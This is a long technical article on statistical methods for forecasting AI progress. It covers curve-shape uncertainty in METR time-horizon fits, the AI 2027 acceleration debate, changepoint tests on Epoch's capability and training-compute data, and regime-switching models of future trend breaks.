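Here q is the average of (x − x̄)² over the data, which is 10 in the 11-point example. A positive c means that growth accelerates. The standard error of c in the example is about 0.010 OOM per year squared.

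If the true curvature is exactly that large, the curve would stay within about 0.15 OOM of the straight line between 2015 and 2025. That is half the typical scatter, so a forecaster would probably not detect the curvature. By 2030, the curve would be 0.92 OOM above the line, a factor of about 8.

The 95% interval for the trend in 2030 had a factor of 4.8 when the forecaster assumed a straight line (c = 0). If the forecaster instead estimates c and happens to get zero, the factor is about 170 with the same residual scatter. The narrower interval is correct only if c is known to be zero, and 11 data points can't establish that.

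### Four curves through METR's data

Jonas Moss (2026), in *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, ran this kind of comparison on time horizons. He used an *item response model*, a standard tool of educational testing. If 200 students sit an exam, their raw scores depend on which questions they got. The model therefore estimates an ability for each student and a difficulty for each question, all at the same time. In the notation of Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, the chance that student i answers question j correctly is

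σ(aⱼ(θᵢ − bⱼ))

where θ is ability, b is difficulty and a is how sharply the question separates strong students from weak ones. In Moss's version, the students are AI models and the questions are METR's tasks. A task's difficulty rises on average with the logarithm of the time it takes a human, plus a random amount, because two one-hour tasks can differ greatly. Ability follows a curve over time. If that curve is a straight line, the time horizon grows exponentially.

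METR estimates time horizons first, then fits a line to them. Moss estimated everything together, which made it easy to swap one curve for another, and he tried four. The table gives the average date at which each curve reaches a 50% time horizon of one month and of 125 years, with 95% credible intervals (ranges that have a 95% probability of containing the date if the model and its prior assumptions are right).

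| Ability over time | Parameters | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 2 | Sep 2028 (Mar 2028–May 2029) | Jul 2032 (Jun 2031–Oct 2033) |
| Quadratic | 3 | Nov 2027 (Mar 2027–Oct 2028) | Dec 2029 (Jul 2028–Mar 2032) |
| Power law | 3 | Jan 2028 (May 2027–Jan 2029) | Jun 2030 (Dec 2028–Jan 2033) |
| Saturating (levels off at a ceiling) | 4 | almost never | almost never |

Moss compared the fits with a leave-one-out score, which measures how much probability a model gives to each result when fitted to all the others. The four scores differ by at most about 6 points, and he concludes that the curves fit equally well.

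At one month, the linear and quadratic dates are 10 months apart, which is less than the 14-month width of the linear interval. At 125 years, they are 31 months apart, which is more than the linear interval's 28-month width. Moss also tried a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. His estimate of that date barely differed from his prior assumption, so the data contain almost no information about it.

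Moss acknowledges that his intervals are too narrow even for a single curve shape, because he treated the human completion times as exactly known. His linear fit also reaches a one-month horizon a year later than Malo and colleagues calculated, although the doubling times are almost the same. If Moss counts a month as about 720 clock hours instead of 167 working hours, that would explain most of the gap.

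### The replies from METR

A METR researcher replied that the data go back to 2019 and that the other curves would probably fit the early models badly. The researcher guessed that a straight line and a slightly accelerating power law would fit best over the whole period. Moss then refitted all four curves to every model METR had measured. The scores now differed by at most about 3 points, so the longer history did not settle which curve was best. The data also had a visible kink that was hard to fit with a single smooth curve.

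The rest of the exchange concerned METR's 80% time horizons. Moss had argued that they are about ten times too long because they describe a task of typical difficulty for its length. The success rate on a randomly chosen task of that length is lower, since hard tasks reduce it more than easy ones raise it. METR's researchers answered that they fit their curves to all tasks of a given length together, so their figures are closer to describing a randomly chosen task. Moss accepted that he had misdescribed the method.

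A statistician who works with METR had built a similar model and got 80% time horizons about twice as long as METR's. The statistician suspected that Moss's horizons were so short because he had included tasks whose length researchers had only guessed.

The choice of curve affects forecast dates more than this dispute does. Moving from the typical task to the random one delays Moss's 80% dates by 10 to 20 months. Under the random-task definition, the linear and quadratic dates for 125 years are 44 months apart.

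### The case for faster-than-exponential growth

When several shapes fit the data about equally well, forecasters need other arguments for choosing between them. The best-known argument for acceleration comes from *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), the forecast behind *AI 2027*, a scenario about the arrival of superhuman AI. It estimates when a company would have a superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply. One of its methods extends the 80% time horizon from 15 minutes to the level Lifland and Jurkovic thought such a coder would need.

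Each run of their simulation picks one of three shapes. Eli Lifland gave exponential growth a probability of 45%, faster growth 45% and slower growth 10%. Nikola Jurkovic gave them 50%, 40% and 10%. In the faster case, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, and in the slower case it takes 10% more. If the first doubling takes T months and each later one takes r times as long as the one before, n doublings take

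T(1 − rⁿ)/(1 − r)

Lifland's median requirement was a time horizon of ten working years, about 16.3 doublings away. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the forecasters' median, exponential growth reaches that horizon in 73 months, the faster curve in 37 and the slower one in 168. The full simulation also lets AI speed up research, which shortens all three times. Jurkovic's median requirement was a time horizon of only 1.5 months, about 10 doublings away, so the curve's shape made less difference to his result. Exponential growth takes 45 months to reach it and the faster curve takes 29.

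The AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* explains the main reason for expecting acceleration. People finish long projects using general skills, such as planning, splitting the work into stages and recovering from mistakes. An AI that has learned these skills can apply them to projects of any length. Going from one-second to one-day projects should therefore require more new skills than going from one-year to 100,000-year projects, although the two ratios are similar. Lifland and Jurkovic also pointed to the faster growth since 2024, but noted that this evidence came from few models.

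In June 2025, a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a critique of the forecast. One objection was that infinitely many curves are "faster than exponential", and the forecasters had put 40–45% probability on one of them without much justification. To illustrate this, titotal fitted two accelerating three-parameter curves to METR's time-horizon data. The curves were almost indistinguishable over the past, but by 2030 one had reached an infinite time horizon and the other a horizon of a few months.

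Another objection was to the formula itself. When r is 0.9, any number of doublings takes at most 10T, or 45 months, in total. The time horizon therefore becomes infinite by then, whether it starts at 15 minutes or at a nanosecond.

titotal also doubted the argument about skills. Short tasks have far more tutorials and worked examples than long ones, and current AI depends heavily on such material, so long tasks could be relatively harder for it. With only 11 data points, titotal thought METR was right to fit nothing more complicated than an exponential. That is a good reason to prefer the exponential as a central estimate. It is not a reason to leave the other shapes out of the interval, because a small dataset is also bad at ruling them out.

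The *AI 2027* forecasters agreed that many curves fit and that the recent speed-up was weak evidence. They responded to the nanosecond example by arguing that the pace of doubling depends on how capable the AI already is, so anyone who lowers the starting time horizon should also lengthen the first doubling. This is a fair defence of the formula, but it doesn't help to determine r. Raising r from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles the time to an infinite time horizon, from 45 to 90 months.

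Their main argument now rests on how a time horizon is defined. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes people, so an AI that outperformed people at every length would not drop below 80% success at any length, and its time horizon would be infinite. To reach infinity with a finite amount of effective compute, the time horizon has to grow faster than exponentially at some point.

A reader of AI Futures Project's blog objected that even a superintelligence is a finite system, whose time horizon could keep rising from 100 years to 1,000 and beyond without ever becoming infinite. METR's definition of time horizon allows this, because it measures absolute success rather than success relative to people. By that measure, METR's human testers had a time horizon of about an hour and a half, partly because many gave up on long tasks.

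Even if the argument from the definition is right, it doesn't show when the acceleration starts. Lifland guesses that it becomes substantial at time horizons of weeks to months, and he considers the formula too aggressive for shorter ones. METR's reliable measurements end at 16 hours, below the range where he expects substantial acceleration. He still concluded that he should have given acceleration a probability above 45%.

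In May 2025, before the critique appeared, Lifland changed the simulation so that growth accelerates from the start in 25% of runs. The chance that growth has begun to accelerate now also rises with the time horizon. By titotal's reading of the code, about 90% of runs accelerate eventually. The change delayed the median date by five months.

### One parameter and two decades

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) replaced the earlier forecast and puts full automation of coding about three to five years later than that forecast did. It keeps r, renamed the *doubling difficulty growth factor*, but applies it to the effective compute each doubling requires instead of the months each doubling takes. Lifland's median for the factor is 0.92.

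According to Thomas Kwa's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (METR, 2026), this factor could move the arrival of an automated coder from 2028 to 2049. The 2049 date comes from setting the factor to 1, which makes the time horizon grow exponentially with the logarithm of effective compute. Another user who set it to 1 got 2042, so the exact date probably depends on other settings too.

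Kwa thinks the time horizon is too poorly defined to estimate this factor precisely. He would prefer to measure how much AI speeds up researchers' work, and he built a model that doesn't use time horizons and has 8 parameters instead of 33. The model's median date for automating 99% of AI research is in 2032.

That model also assumes a curve shape, with the automated share of research following an S-curve in the logarithm of effective compute. Kwa acknowledges that the future may not follow this curve. Lifland doubts that measuring the speed-up will narrow the intervals much, since researchers have little evidence so far about its size or trend.

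### Choosing the weights

A forecaster can mix shapes in the same way as time windows, with a weight for each, and can base the weights on predictive fit. The simplest rule makes each weight proportional to e raised to the power of the leave-one-out score. Under this rule, a shape that leads another by 6 points gets about 400 times its weight, and a 3-point lead gives about 20 times. The rule ignores the sampling error in the scores, so it would practically eliminate shapes that Moss considers indistinguishable from the best one. *Stacking* instead picks the weights that give the combined prediction the best leave-one-out score. It is less brittle, but it can still give a weight of zero to a shape that adds nothing to predictions of past data.

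Both methods also measure how well a curve fits within the range of known results, not how well it predicts later ones. Leaving out one result tests how well a curve fills a gap, and all four of Moss's curves do that about equally well. Hiding the newest AI models and predicting their results from the older ones would be closer to forecasting, although it would leave few models to score.

Fit is more useful for ruling shapes out, though even that requires care. Moss's power law can represent growth slower than exponential, but the data favoured parameter values that make growth faster than exponential. However, the saturating curve, which must eventually slow down, fits about as well, so the data are evidence against a slowdown only if we assume the power law.

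The other source of weights is argument, as in *AI 2027*. These weights should depend on the threshold, because the case for acceleration is stronger for time horizons of months than for horizons of hours. The forecaster should also avoid counting the same evidence twice. Lifland and Jurkovic used the faster growth since 2024 both to shorten their estimate of the current doubling time and to support their expectation of further acceleration.

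They also used the same current doubling time for every shape. An accelerating curve fitted to the same history would normally have a shorter doubling time today than a straight line, so each shape needs its own fitted parameters.

A reasonable compromise is to drop the shapes that clearly miss the data and divide the weight among the rest according to the arguments for each. Moss gives the example of a forecaster who believes in acceleration and puts half the weight on the quadratic and half on the power law.

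### Mixing the linear and quadratic forecasts

Suppose a forecaster can't decide between Moss's linear and quadratic curves and gives each a weight of one half. In each run, the forecaster samples a curve using those weights, draws a complete set of parameters from its fit, and follows that curve to the threshold. Log-normal distributions of the time from January 2026 to the threshold closely match Moss's published dates and intervals, so the forecaster can use them to approximate the result.

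For a one-month time horizon, the average date is April 2028, and the 95% interval runs from about April 2027 to April 2029. For a 125-year horizon, the average is in spring 2031, and the interval runs from about September 2028 to August 2033. This second interval is 59 months wide, compared with 28 months for the linear curve and 44 for the quadratic. The difference between the two shapes accounts for nearly three quarters of the variance.

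The average is a poor summary here because the distribution has two humps. Only about 16% of runs cross the 125-year threshold in 2031, roughly half as many as in 2032. Reporting a probability for each shape alongside the mixture is more informative. The chance of crossing by the end of 2030 is about 85% under the quadratic curve and less than 1% under the linear one, so the mixture's probability depends almost entirely on the weight given to each shape. It is just over 40% here, and would be just over 20% with a weight of one quarter on the quadratic.

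Averaging the parameters would give a very different forecast. The linear curve has no curvature, so the average curve would have half the curvature of the quadratic one. By a rough reconstruction from the published dates, it would reach 125 years in late 2030. Every run would be scattered around that date, although the forecaster thought that either the linear or the quadratic curve was right. Some shapes, such as a power law and a quadratic, can't be averaged this way because the power law's exponent has no counterpart in the quadratic.

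Averaging the simulated dates is no better. If each run drew one date from each curve and took the midpoint, the standard deviation for the 125-year threshold would be about 7 months, compared with 18 months for the mixture. The forecaster would appear slightly more certain than someone who knew the linear curve was right.

If the saturating curve gets a weight of 10%, about 10% of runs never reach the threshold. The average crossing date is then undefined, but you can still calculate the median and the probability of crossing by a given year.

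All of these shapes are smooth, but METR's data has a kink that a different kind of curve may fit better. Moss thinks two straight lines, with a break around the release of OpenAI's o1, look like a better fit to METR's original charts than a single line, but he did not fit the two lines to the data.

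## Finding breaks in the historical record

A forecaster who fits two straight lines has to estimate when the pace changed as well as the growth rate on each side of that date. *Changepoint models* do both. The simplest version is

y(t) = a + g t + d · max(0, t − k)

Here k is the date of the break, g is the slope before it and g + d is the slope after it. The last term is zero until k, so the two lines meet there. Some versions add another term that lets the level jump as well.

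If the break date k is known, this is an ordinary regression. Otherwise, the forecaster fits the two lines for each of many candidate dates and picks the date with the smallest sum of squared residuals (RSS). The forecaster skips dates near either end of the record, where one line would depend on only a few points.

A bent line always fits at least as well as a straight one, because it becomes straight when d is zero. Forecasters therefore compare the two with scores that penalize extra parameters:

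AIC = n ln(RSS/n) + 2p

BIC = n ln(RSS/n) + p ln n

Here n is the number of points and p is the number of parameters. The straight line has two parameters and the bent one has four, counting k. Lower scores are better. BIC has the heavier penalty when there are eight or more points.

### The 2024 break in the Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* fits this model to the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which puts AI models on one scale using their scores on many benchmarks. The data cover 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025, of which 17 set a record. Epoch tried 5,000 break dates, and April 8, 2024 fitted the records best. The index rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 points a year after it, which Epoch rounds to a 90% acceleration.

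Adding the break removes about 42% of the squared error and lowers AIC from 48.8 to 43.6 and BIC from 50.4 to 47.0. Epoch converts the BIC difference into a Bayes factor of 5.7, meaning that the data are 5.7 times as probable with the break as without it. This would raise a prior probability of 50% for a break to 85%, and a prior of 20% to 59%.

Epoch also refitted the model to resampled data. The 90% intervals were 6 to 11 points a year for the rate before the break, 13 to 18 for the rate after it, and March 2023 to August 2024 for its date. In 2,000 resamples of the records, the bent line had the better AIC 90% of the time and the better BIC about 80% of the time. This shows that the result doesn't depend on one or two models, but the break could still be due to chance, because most resamples will contain any bend that chance put in the original data.

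The slope before the break is less reliable than the slope after it, because only six of the 17 records came before April 8, 2024. Four of those six date from December 2021 to March 2022. Epoch advises caution about scores that old, and the interval for the earliest, DeepMind's Gopher, runs from 82 to 110. The record rose by only 1.5 points between GPT-4 in March 2023 and April 2024, so the slope of 8.3 points a year averages a fast rise before GPT-4 with almost no rise in the year after it. Epoch reports that excluding models from before 2023 does not substantially change its conclusions.

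### Testing a date chosen from the data

Searching for the best break date amounts to running many tests and keeping the most favourable result, and the ordinary test for a change in slope does not allow for this. For 17 records with Epoch's release dates, a rough calculation suggests that a nominal 5% test would find a break in as many as 23% of series that had none. For Epoch's data, the ordinary test at April 8 gives a p-value (the chance of at least as large an improvement in fit if there were no break) of about 0.7%. Allowing for the search raises it to about 4%, which is still evidence for a break, but much weaker than the ordinary test implies. These figures assume independent errors with equal variance.

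Econometricians have developed tests that account for searching over possible break dates. Donald Andrews's *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point* (1993) derives thresholds for the largest test statistic over all candidate dates. Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron's *Estimating and Testing Linear Models with Multiple Structural Changes* (1998) extends the approach to several breaks and derives confidence intervals for their dates. For each possible number of breaks, the method finds the dates that minimize the total squared error. It then tests one break against none, two against one, and so on, stopping when another break no longer improves the fit enough. Bai and Perron's standard thresholds are for large samples and do not cover a plain time trend, so they are poorly suited to a dozen AI models.

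With so few points, it is better to simulate what the search would find if there were no break:

1. Fit one straight line and estimate the scatter around it.
2. Generate thousands of artificial series from that line, with the same dates and random noise.
3. Run the whole search on each series and store the improvement in fit.
4. Count how often the improvement is at least as large as in the real data.

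The 38% rate of false accelerations mentioned earlier came from simulations of this kind for *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. The result depends on the noise in step 2. Perron showed that a break can look like a unit root. The reverse is also true, because a random walk wanders and a search will often find bends in it. A forecaster who isn't sure that shocks fade should also run the simulation with persistent shocks.

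In a *Bayesian changepoint model*, the forecaster assigns a prior probability to each candidate break date and to there being no break, instead of choosing a single date. The data then raise or lower these probabilities. Each draw from the posterior contains a date and the two slopes that go with it, so the growth estimate reflects uncertainty about the date. However, the results depend on the prior for the size of the change. A very wide prior makes a break look less likely, because it gives much of its probability to huge changes that fit the data badly.

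### Why the date came before reasoning models

Epoch links the acceleration to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. But OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, on September 12, 2024, more than three weeks after the end of Epoch's interval for the break date. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, a LessWrong post, raises the same problem for time horizons, where the faster trend starts in February or March 2024 in a two-line fit.

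The requirement that the two lines meet probably explains much of this. In April 2026, Epoch AI also fitted separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models, which allowed a jump in level as well as a change in slope. In its September 2026 update, the line for reasoning models is about 4.7 points above the line for non-reasoning models on o1-preview's release date, and it rises about 7.8 points a year faster. The two lines cross in February 2024 if extended backwards. A model that doesn't allow a jump will therefore tend to put the break well before September 2024, even if nothing changed until then.

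The April 2026 analysis was also a harder test than the original. Epoch fitted eight curve shapes to the early part of each of four series, predicted the later part, then added one observation and repeated this. The series were the ECI, METR's time horizons, an index of mathematics benchmarks and WeirdML, a set of machine-learning tasks. The separate lines predicted best across the first three, although several accelerating curves also did well on individual measures. WeirdML showed no acceleration, but it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. Epoch cautions that the other three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where automatic checking makes reinforcement learning easier.

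In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on Epoch AI's index, within a point of Epoch's line for reasoning models. In November 2026, Epoch's Alexander Barry and Emilia Álvarez moved the index to a Bayesian model with better-justified uncertainty estimates. A forecaster who uses the new scores should re-estimate the date of the break and the slopes instead of copying the old values.

### The record for training compute

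In 2022 Jaime Sevilla and colleagues at Epoch AI divided the history of training compute since 1952 into three eras. Compute doubled about every 20 months until sometime between 2010 and 2012, then about every 6 months once deep learning took off. Around 2015 or 2016, large companies began training systems with 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as others of the same year, and compute for these large systems doubled about every 10 months. The researchers called this division into eras one of their more speculative contributions. The large systems formed a separate group alongside the older trend, so the slower rate reflects a change in which models were counted as well as any change in pace.

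In 2024 Epoch AI looked for breaks again with three times as many compute estimates. It defined frontier models as those among the ten largest to date at release, and required at least ten models on each side of a break. A bend in January 2018 lowered the BIC by 21 points and beat a straight line in all 1,000 resamples. Growth after the slowdown was 4.2x a year, with a 90% interval of 3.6x to 4.9x. Epoch gives an 80% interval of October 2016 to August 2019 for the date of the break, although a table in its appendix labels the same range a 90% interval.

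Epoch warns that neither the date nor the rates are robust. Its preferred fit leaves out AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two game-playing systems that used most of their compute to simulate games.

| Models | Jump in level allowed? | Break | Growth after it (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten largest, without AlphaGo | No | January 2018 | 4.2x (3.6x–4.9x) |
| Ten largest, without AlphaGo | Yes | August 2018 | 4.8x (3.8x–6.0x) |
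| Ten largest, with AlphaGo | No | January 2018 | 3.3x (2.8x–4.1x) |
| Ten largest, with AlphaGo | Yes | June 2018 | 4.4x (3.7x–5.3x) |
| Ten largest language models | No | June 2020 | 5.0x (3.1x–7.3x) |

Over five years, the difference between growing 3.3x and 4.8x a year compounds to a factor of 6.5. Epoch suggests that the 2018 slowdown came when developers outgrew small clusters of chips and needed large dedicated ones, but it isn't confident in this explanation. The break for language models may have a different cause, since Epoch thinks they were catching up with the rest of the field until about 2020.

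When Epoch looked at all notable models instead of the largest ones, it found no robust evidence of a break. Forcing a bend in the fitted trend gave a 90% interval for recent growth of 3.9x to more than 100,000x a year. In some resamples the best break fell in late 2023, so the final slope was estimated from only a few months of data.

Recent breaks in capability have the same problem. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports two estimates that Anthropic made with its own version of the ECI when it announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Progress sped up by a factor of 1.86 if the break is placed at Claude Opus 4.5, and by 4.28 if it is placed at Opus 4.6, which was released two months before Mythos Preview. Epoch's public index stayed on its straight-line trend through June, though its scores are not directly comparable with Anthropic's.

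A new break is still possible. According to Globaia, METR estimated in November 2026 that progress at Anthropic had about doubled, but acknowledged that the public has to rely on METR's judgment much more than is ideal.

### How little the past breaks add up to

Detecting a break lets the forecaster estimate the current growth rate. Simulating future breaks requires knowing how long growth regimes last and how much the rate changes between them. A forecaster could estimate both from a collection of breaks, but these series contain very few.

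| Break | Before | After | Ratio of slopes | Length of the regime it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute, 2010–2012 | doubling in 20 months | doubling in 6 months | 3.3 | at least 58 years |
| Frontier compute, about 2018 | about 7x a year | 4.2x a year | 0.7 | 6 to 8 years |
| ECI, about April 2024 | 8.3 points a year | 15.5 points a year | 1.9 | at least 2.3 years |

Epoch's estimate of about 7x is for frontier models up to June 2020, so it includes some of the slower period. Two of the three regimes were already under way when the data began, so only one has a known start and end. If regime lengths followed an exponential distribution, a single observed length of eight years would give a 95% interval of 2 to about 300 years for the average length.

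A forecaster can learn little more from the ratios. With three values drawn from a bell curve, the 95% interval for the standard deviation runs from half the estimate to more than six times the estimate. Pooling these three also makes sense only if breaks in compute and in benchmark scores come from similar processes, which is doubtful. Large changes are easier to detect than small ones, so the sample probably overstates the size of a typical change.

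### When to use the later slope

A break can be real and still too small to be worth modelling. Suppose the growth rate in the 11-point example changed in 2020. A single line through all the data has a standard error of 0.029 OOM a year, but it misses the current rate by half the change. A line through 2020–2025 has no such bias, but its standard error is 0.072. The expected squared errors are equal when the change is about 0.13 OOM a year, for example from 3.2x to 4.3x. For smaller changes, the single line estimates the current rate better, even if the forecaster knows exactly when the break happened.

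That is a good argument against fitting a break at every bend in a noisy series, but it applies only to the central estimate. At the break-even size, the single line's 95% interval would miss the current rate about half the time.

Missing a larger break, such as the 2018 slowdown, can cause a large forecast error. In June 2020, data on frontier models since 2010 showed training compute growing 6.9x a year, with a 90% interval of 5.9x to 8.0x. Extrapolating from GPT-3 at the rates in that interval puts the largest model of December 2023 between 1.6e26 and 4.6e26 operations. Epoch's estimate for Gemini Ultra, released that month, is 5e25, about a third of the low end. The post-slowdown rate of 4.2x a year would have predicted this almost exactly, but a forecaster in 2020 would have had only about two years of data to estimate it.

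The forecaster can give each fit a weight instead of deciding whether a break is real. For the ECI, equal prior odds and Epoch's Bayes factor would put 85% of runs on the bent line and 15% on a single line through the same 17 records. The bent line has a slope of about 15.5 points a year, and the single line about 10.9. A forecaster who thinks the errors are correlated should give the single line more weight, because the Bayes factor assumes they are independent.

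## Giving a future change of trend a probability

A simulation that keeps the growth rate constant after the latest break assumes there will be no more breaks, even though the forecaster has just fitted one to the historical data. To include future breaks, the forecaster can have the simulation switch between a few fixed growth rates, draw each new rate from a distribution based on past rates, or model whatever would cause a break.

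### Switching between fixed growth rates

In *A New Approach to the Economic Analysis of Nonstationary Time Series*, Hamilton (1989) modelled US output as switching occasionally between a positive growth rate and a negative one, which corresponds to a recession. Each growth rate defines a regime, and the regimes follow a *Markov chain*, so the probability of switching depends only on the current regime and not on how long it has lasted.

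Suppose that training compute grows by 0.6 OOM a year. At the start of each year, including the first, there is a 10% chance that growth drops to 0.2 OOM a year for good. The probability of no break in ten years is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. The chance that growth is still fast in year k is 0.9ᵏ, so expected growth over ten years is

10 × 0.2 + 0.4 × (0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9¹⁰) ≈ 4.3 OOM

Growth over ten years would be 6 OOM without a break and 2 OOM if the break came immediately. The standard deviation of the possible outcomes is 1.5 OOM. In the 11-point example, the standard error of the slope was 0.029 OOM a year, which adds up to only 0.29 OOM over ten years. A modest yearly risk of a break can therefore add about five times as much uncertainty as the sampling error.

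The drop may be temporary. Hamilton argues in *Regime-Switching Models* (2005) that it is often more natural to let a series switch back. If the slow regime has a 20% chance of ending each year, expected growth rises to about 5.0 OOM.

The forecaster may also be unsure which regime the series is in now. Hamilton's method updates the probability of each regime after every observation. It first applies the switching probabilities to last year's estimate, then weights each regime by how likely this year's growth would be under it. Suppose the series was certainly in the fast regime until last year, and yearly growth varies around each regime's average with a standard deviation of 0.2 OOM. One year of 0.2 OOM growth then raises the probability of the slow regime to 45%, and a second such year raises it to 88%. After the first slow year, the simulation should start 45% of its runs in the slow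 regime, which lowers expected growth over the next ten years to 3.3 OOM.

The switching probabilities can depend on other variables, such as investment, but Hamilton warns that most series contain too few switches to estimate that relationship accurately. Most applications use only two or three regimes for the same reason.

### Two breaks on record

Training compute has even fewer recorded breaks in trend than most economic series. It has only two, around 2010–2012 and 2018, so the estimated yearly probability of a break depends mostly on when the forecaster starts counting. The last column below assumes that any future break is a permanent drop from 0.6 to 0.2 OOM a year.

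| Reference period | Breaks counted | Yearly probability | No break in ten years | Expected growth (OOM) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1952–2026 | 2 | 2.7% | 76% | 5.5 |
| 2006–2026 | 2 | 10% | 35% | 4.3 |
| 2010–2026 | 2 | 12.5% | 26% | 4.1 |
| 1952–2026, slowdowns only | 1 | 1.4% | 87% | 5.7 |
| 2012–2026, slowdowns only | 1 | 7.1% | 48% | 4.7 |

The 10% in the example corresponds to counting over the last 20 years. No single row is clearly right. The period since 1952 includes decades in which computing research had little in common with today's industry, and a break in those decades could go unnoticed because the data are sparse. Starting in 2010 overstates the frequency, because the forecaster chose that year knowing that a break happened then. Counting both breaks is also questionable when the simulated event is a slowdown, since the earlier break was an acceleration.

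The sampling error is large even for a fixed period. Two breaks in 20 years give a 95% interval of about 1% to 32% for the yearly probability, so the chance of ten years without a break could be as high as 88% or as low as 2%.

A simulation can draw the yearly probability of a break from a distribution, but each run should draw once and use that value for every year. If 2.7% and 12.5% are equally likely, the chance of no break in ten years is 51%. Using their average of 7.6% in every run would give 45%.

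### Drawing the next growth rate from past ones

The switching model also needs a growth rate for the new regime, and the 0.2 in the example was an assumption. *Forecasting Time Series Subject to Multiple Structural Breaks* (Pesaran, Pettenuzzo and Timmermann, 2006) instead treats the parameters of each past regime as draws from a common distribution. It estimates that distribution from the past regimes and draws the parameters of any future regime from it. The next regime will therefore probably resemble the past ones if those were similar to each other, and the forecast becomes less certain if they differed widely.

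The simulation works as follows:

1. Estimate the past breaks and the parameters of each regime.
2. Estimate the common distribution and the probability that a regime continues for another period.
3. In each run, use the parameters of the current regime until a simulated break occurs.
4. At a break, draw new parameters from the common distribution and continue.

In the 2004 working paper, Pesaran and colleagues tested the method on the interest rate of three-month US Treasury bills. They found six breaks between 1947 and 1997, then forecast each month from 1998 to 2002. The typical error (root mean square) was 1.36 percentage points, compared with 2.06 for a model fitted to the whole history without breaks and 2.00 for one fitted to the latest five years. In 2001 and 2002, the actual rate fell in the outer tenth of the forecast distribution two thirds of the time when the method ruled out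 future breaks, and never when it allowed for them.

This is encouraging, but all the forecasts start from December 1997, and most of the difference comes from one fall in interest rates. Interest rates also tend to stay within a range, so past regimes are more useful for predicting the next one than they would be for the growth of a new technology.

Training compute has had only three regimes, with slopes of about 0.18, 0.85 and 0.62 OOM a year. If the forecaster assumes only that regime slopes follow a bell curve, half the draws for the next slope fall between 0.23 and 0.87. The central 95% runs from −1.1 to 2.2, or from a more than tenfold fall each year to a 170-fold rise. That range is too wide to be useful, so the forecaster has to narrow it with outside knowledge. Pesaran and colleagues had seven regimes and still found their results sensitive to the prior for how much regimes differ.

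The break probability is just as fragile. In the working paper's formula, the probability that the current regime survives another period has the distribution

Beta(a + n, b + 1)

where n is the number of observations in the regime so far, and a and b describe the prior. With a = b = 0.5 and eight yearly observations since 2018, the average yearly break probability is 15%. The added 1 counts the end of a regime, although the current one hasn't ended. Leaving it out gives less than 6%.

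### Epoch's projection from 2022

In its 2022 projection of training compute, Epoch AI combined fitted growth rates with a future change of trend based on judgment. It bootstrapped the growth rates before and after 2010 separately, and identified the slower, earlier rate with Moore's law, the long-run trend in chip improvement. Each simulated path moved from the fast rate towards the slow one around a random "reversion date".

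The distribution of that date came from an argument about cost. If compute use grows much faster than its price falls, spending on it must grow faster than the economy, which can't last. Epoch adapted an earlier analysis of this argument into three scenarios.

| Scenario | Years for the cost of compute to fall tenfold | Years the fast trend can continue | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bearish | 12 | about 8 | 0.75 |
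| Middle of the road | 7 | about 12 | 0.20 |
| Bullish | 4 | about 18 | 0.05 |

Epoch called the weights its best guesses and let readers change them. If R is the reversion date, the printed formula for the blended growth rate is

g*(t) = g(fast)^w × g(slow)^(1−w), with w = exp(−(t − 2022)² / (2(R − 2022)²))

At the reversion date, Epoch's formula gives w, the weight on the fast trend, a value of e^(−0.5), or about 0.61, rather than the one half Epoch states. The weight reaches one half about 18% later, so a reversion date 8 years away is effectively 9.4 years away. Replacing the expression for w with 2 to the power −((t − 2022)/(R − 2022))² would fix this. The effect is small, and with doubling times of 6 and 20 months, the current formula gives growth of 0.37 OOM a year at the reversion date instead of 0.33.

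A bigger problem is that the printed formula for compute, C(2022) e^(g*t), applies the blended rate of year t to all the years since 2022. When growth slows in 2030, the formula also lowers growth in the years before. With a reversion date of 2030, it gives 3.0 orders of magnitude of growth by that year. Adding up the growth year by year gives 4.1, which is 12 times as much compute. The formula also implies that growth falls to 8% a year around 2033 before recovering to the pace of Moore's law.

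Epoch's published medians rise by 3.75 OOM between 2030 and 2040, with no such stall. The printed formula would give a rise of only about 0.6 OOM for a reversion date of 2030 and 2.5 OOM for 2040, so the simulation probably did something different from what the text describes. Anyone who reuses the method should add up the growth year by year.

The result depends heavily on when the trend is judged to change. With yearly growth added up correctly, compute grows by 6.7 orders of magnitude (OOM) between 2022 and 2040 if the fast trend lasts 8 years, 8.0 if it lasts 12 and 9.2 if it lasts 18. The average is 7.1 OOM with Epoch's weights on these three durations, and would be 8.0 with equal weights.

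Epoch also narrowed the uncertainty about the slow rate. It took the geometric mean of the bootstrapped estimate and a fixed rate equivalent to a 20-month doubling time, which halves the spread on a log scale. Epoch explained that Moore's law is too well established to justify the wide error bars of the early compute data. That is a reasonable use of outside knowledge about the past. But the slow rate drives the later decades of the projection, and Epoch thought Moore's law might break down during those decades, a possibility the narrower distribution leaves out.

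The projection doesn't include a physical limit either. Its median passes 10³⁵ operations around 2049 and reaches 10⁴³ by 2080. In a later Epoch analysis of microprocessor energy efficiency, Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that training runs beyond 10³⁵ operations would probably require radically different hardware.

### Causes of a slowdown

A model of what would cause a break in the trend can supply both the date of the break and the growth rate after it. If developers stopped increasing their budgets, training compute would grow only as fast as chip performance per dollar. Epoch currently puts that growth at 1.49x a year, or 0.17 OOM a year, which is close to the 0.2 assumed in the switching example.

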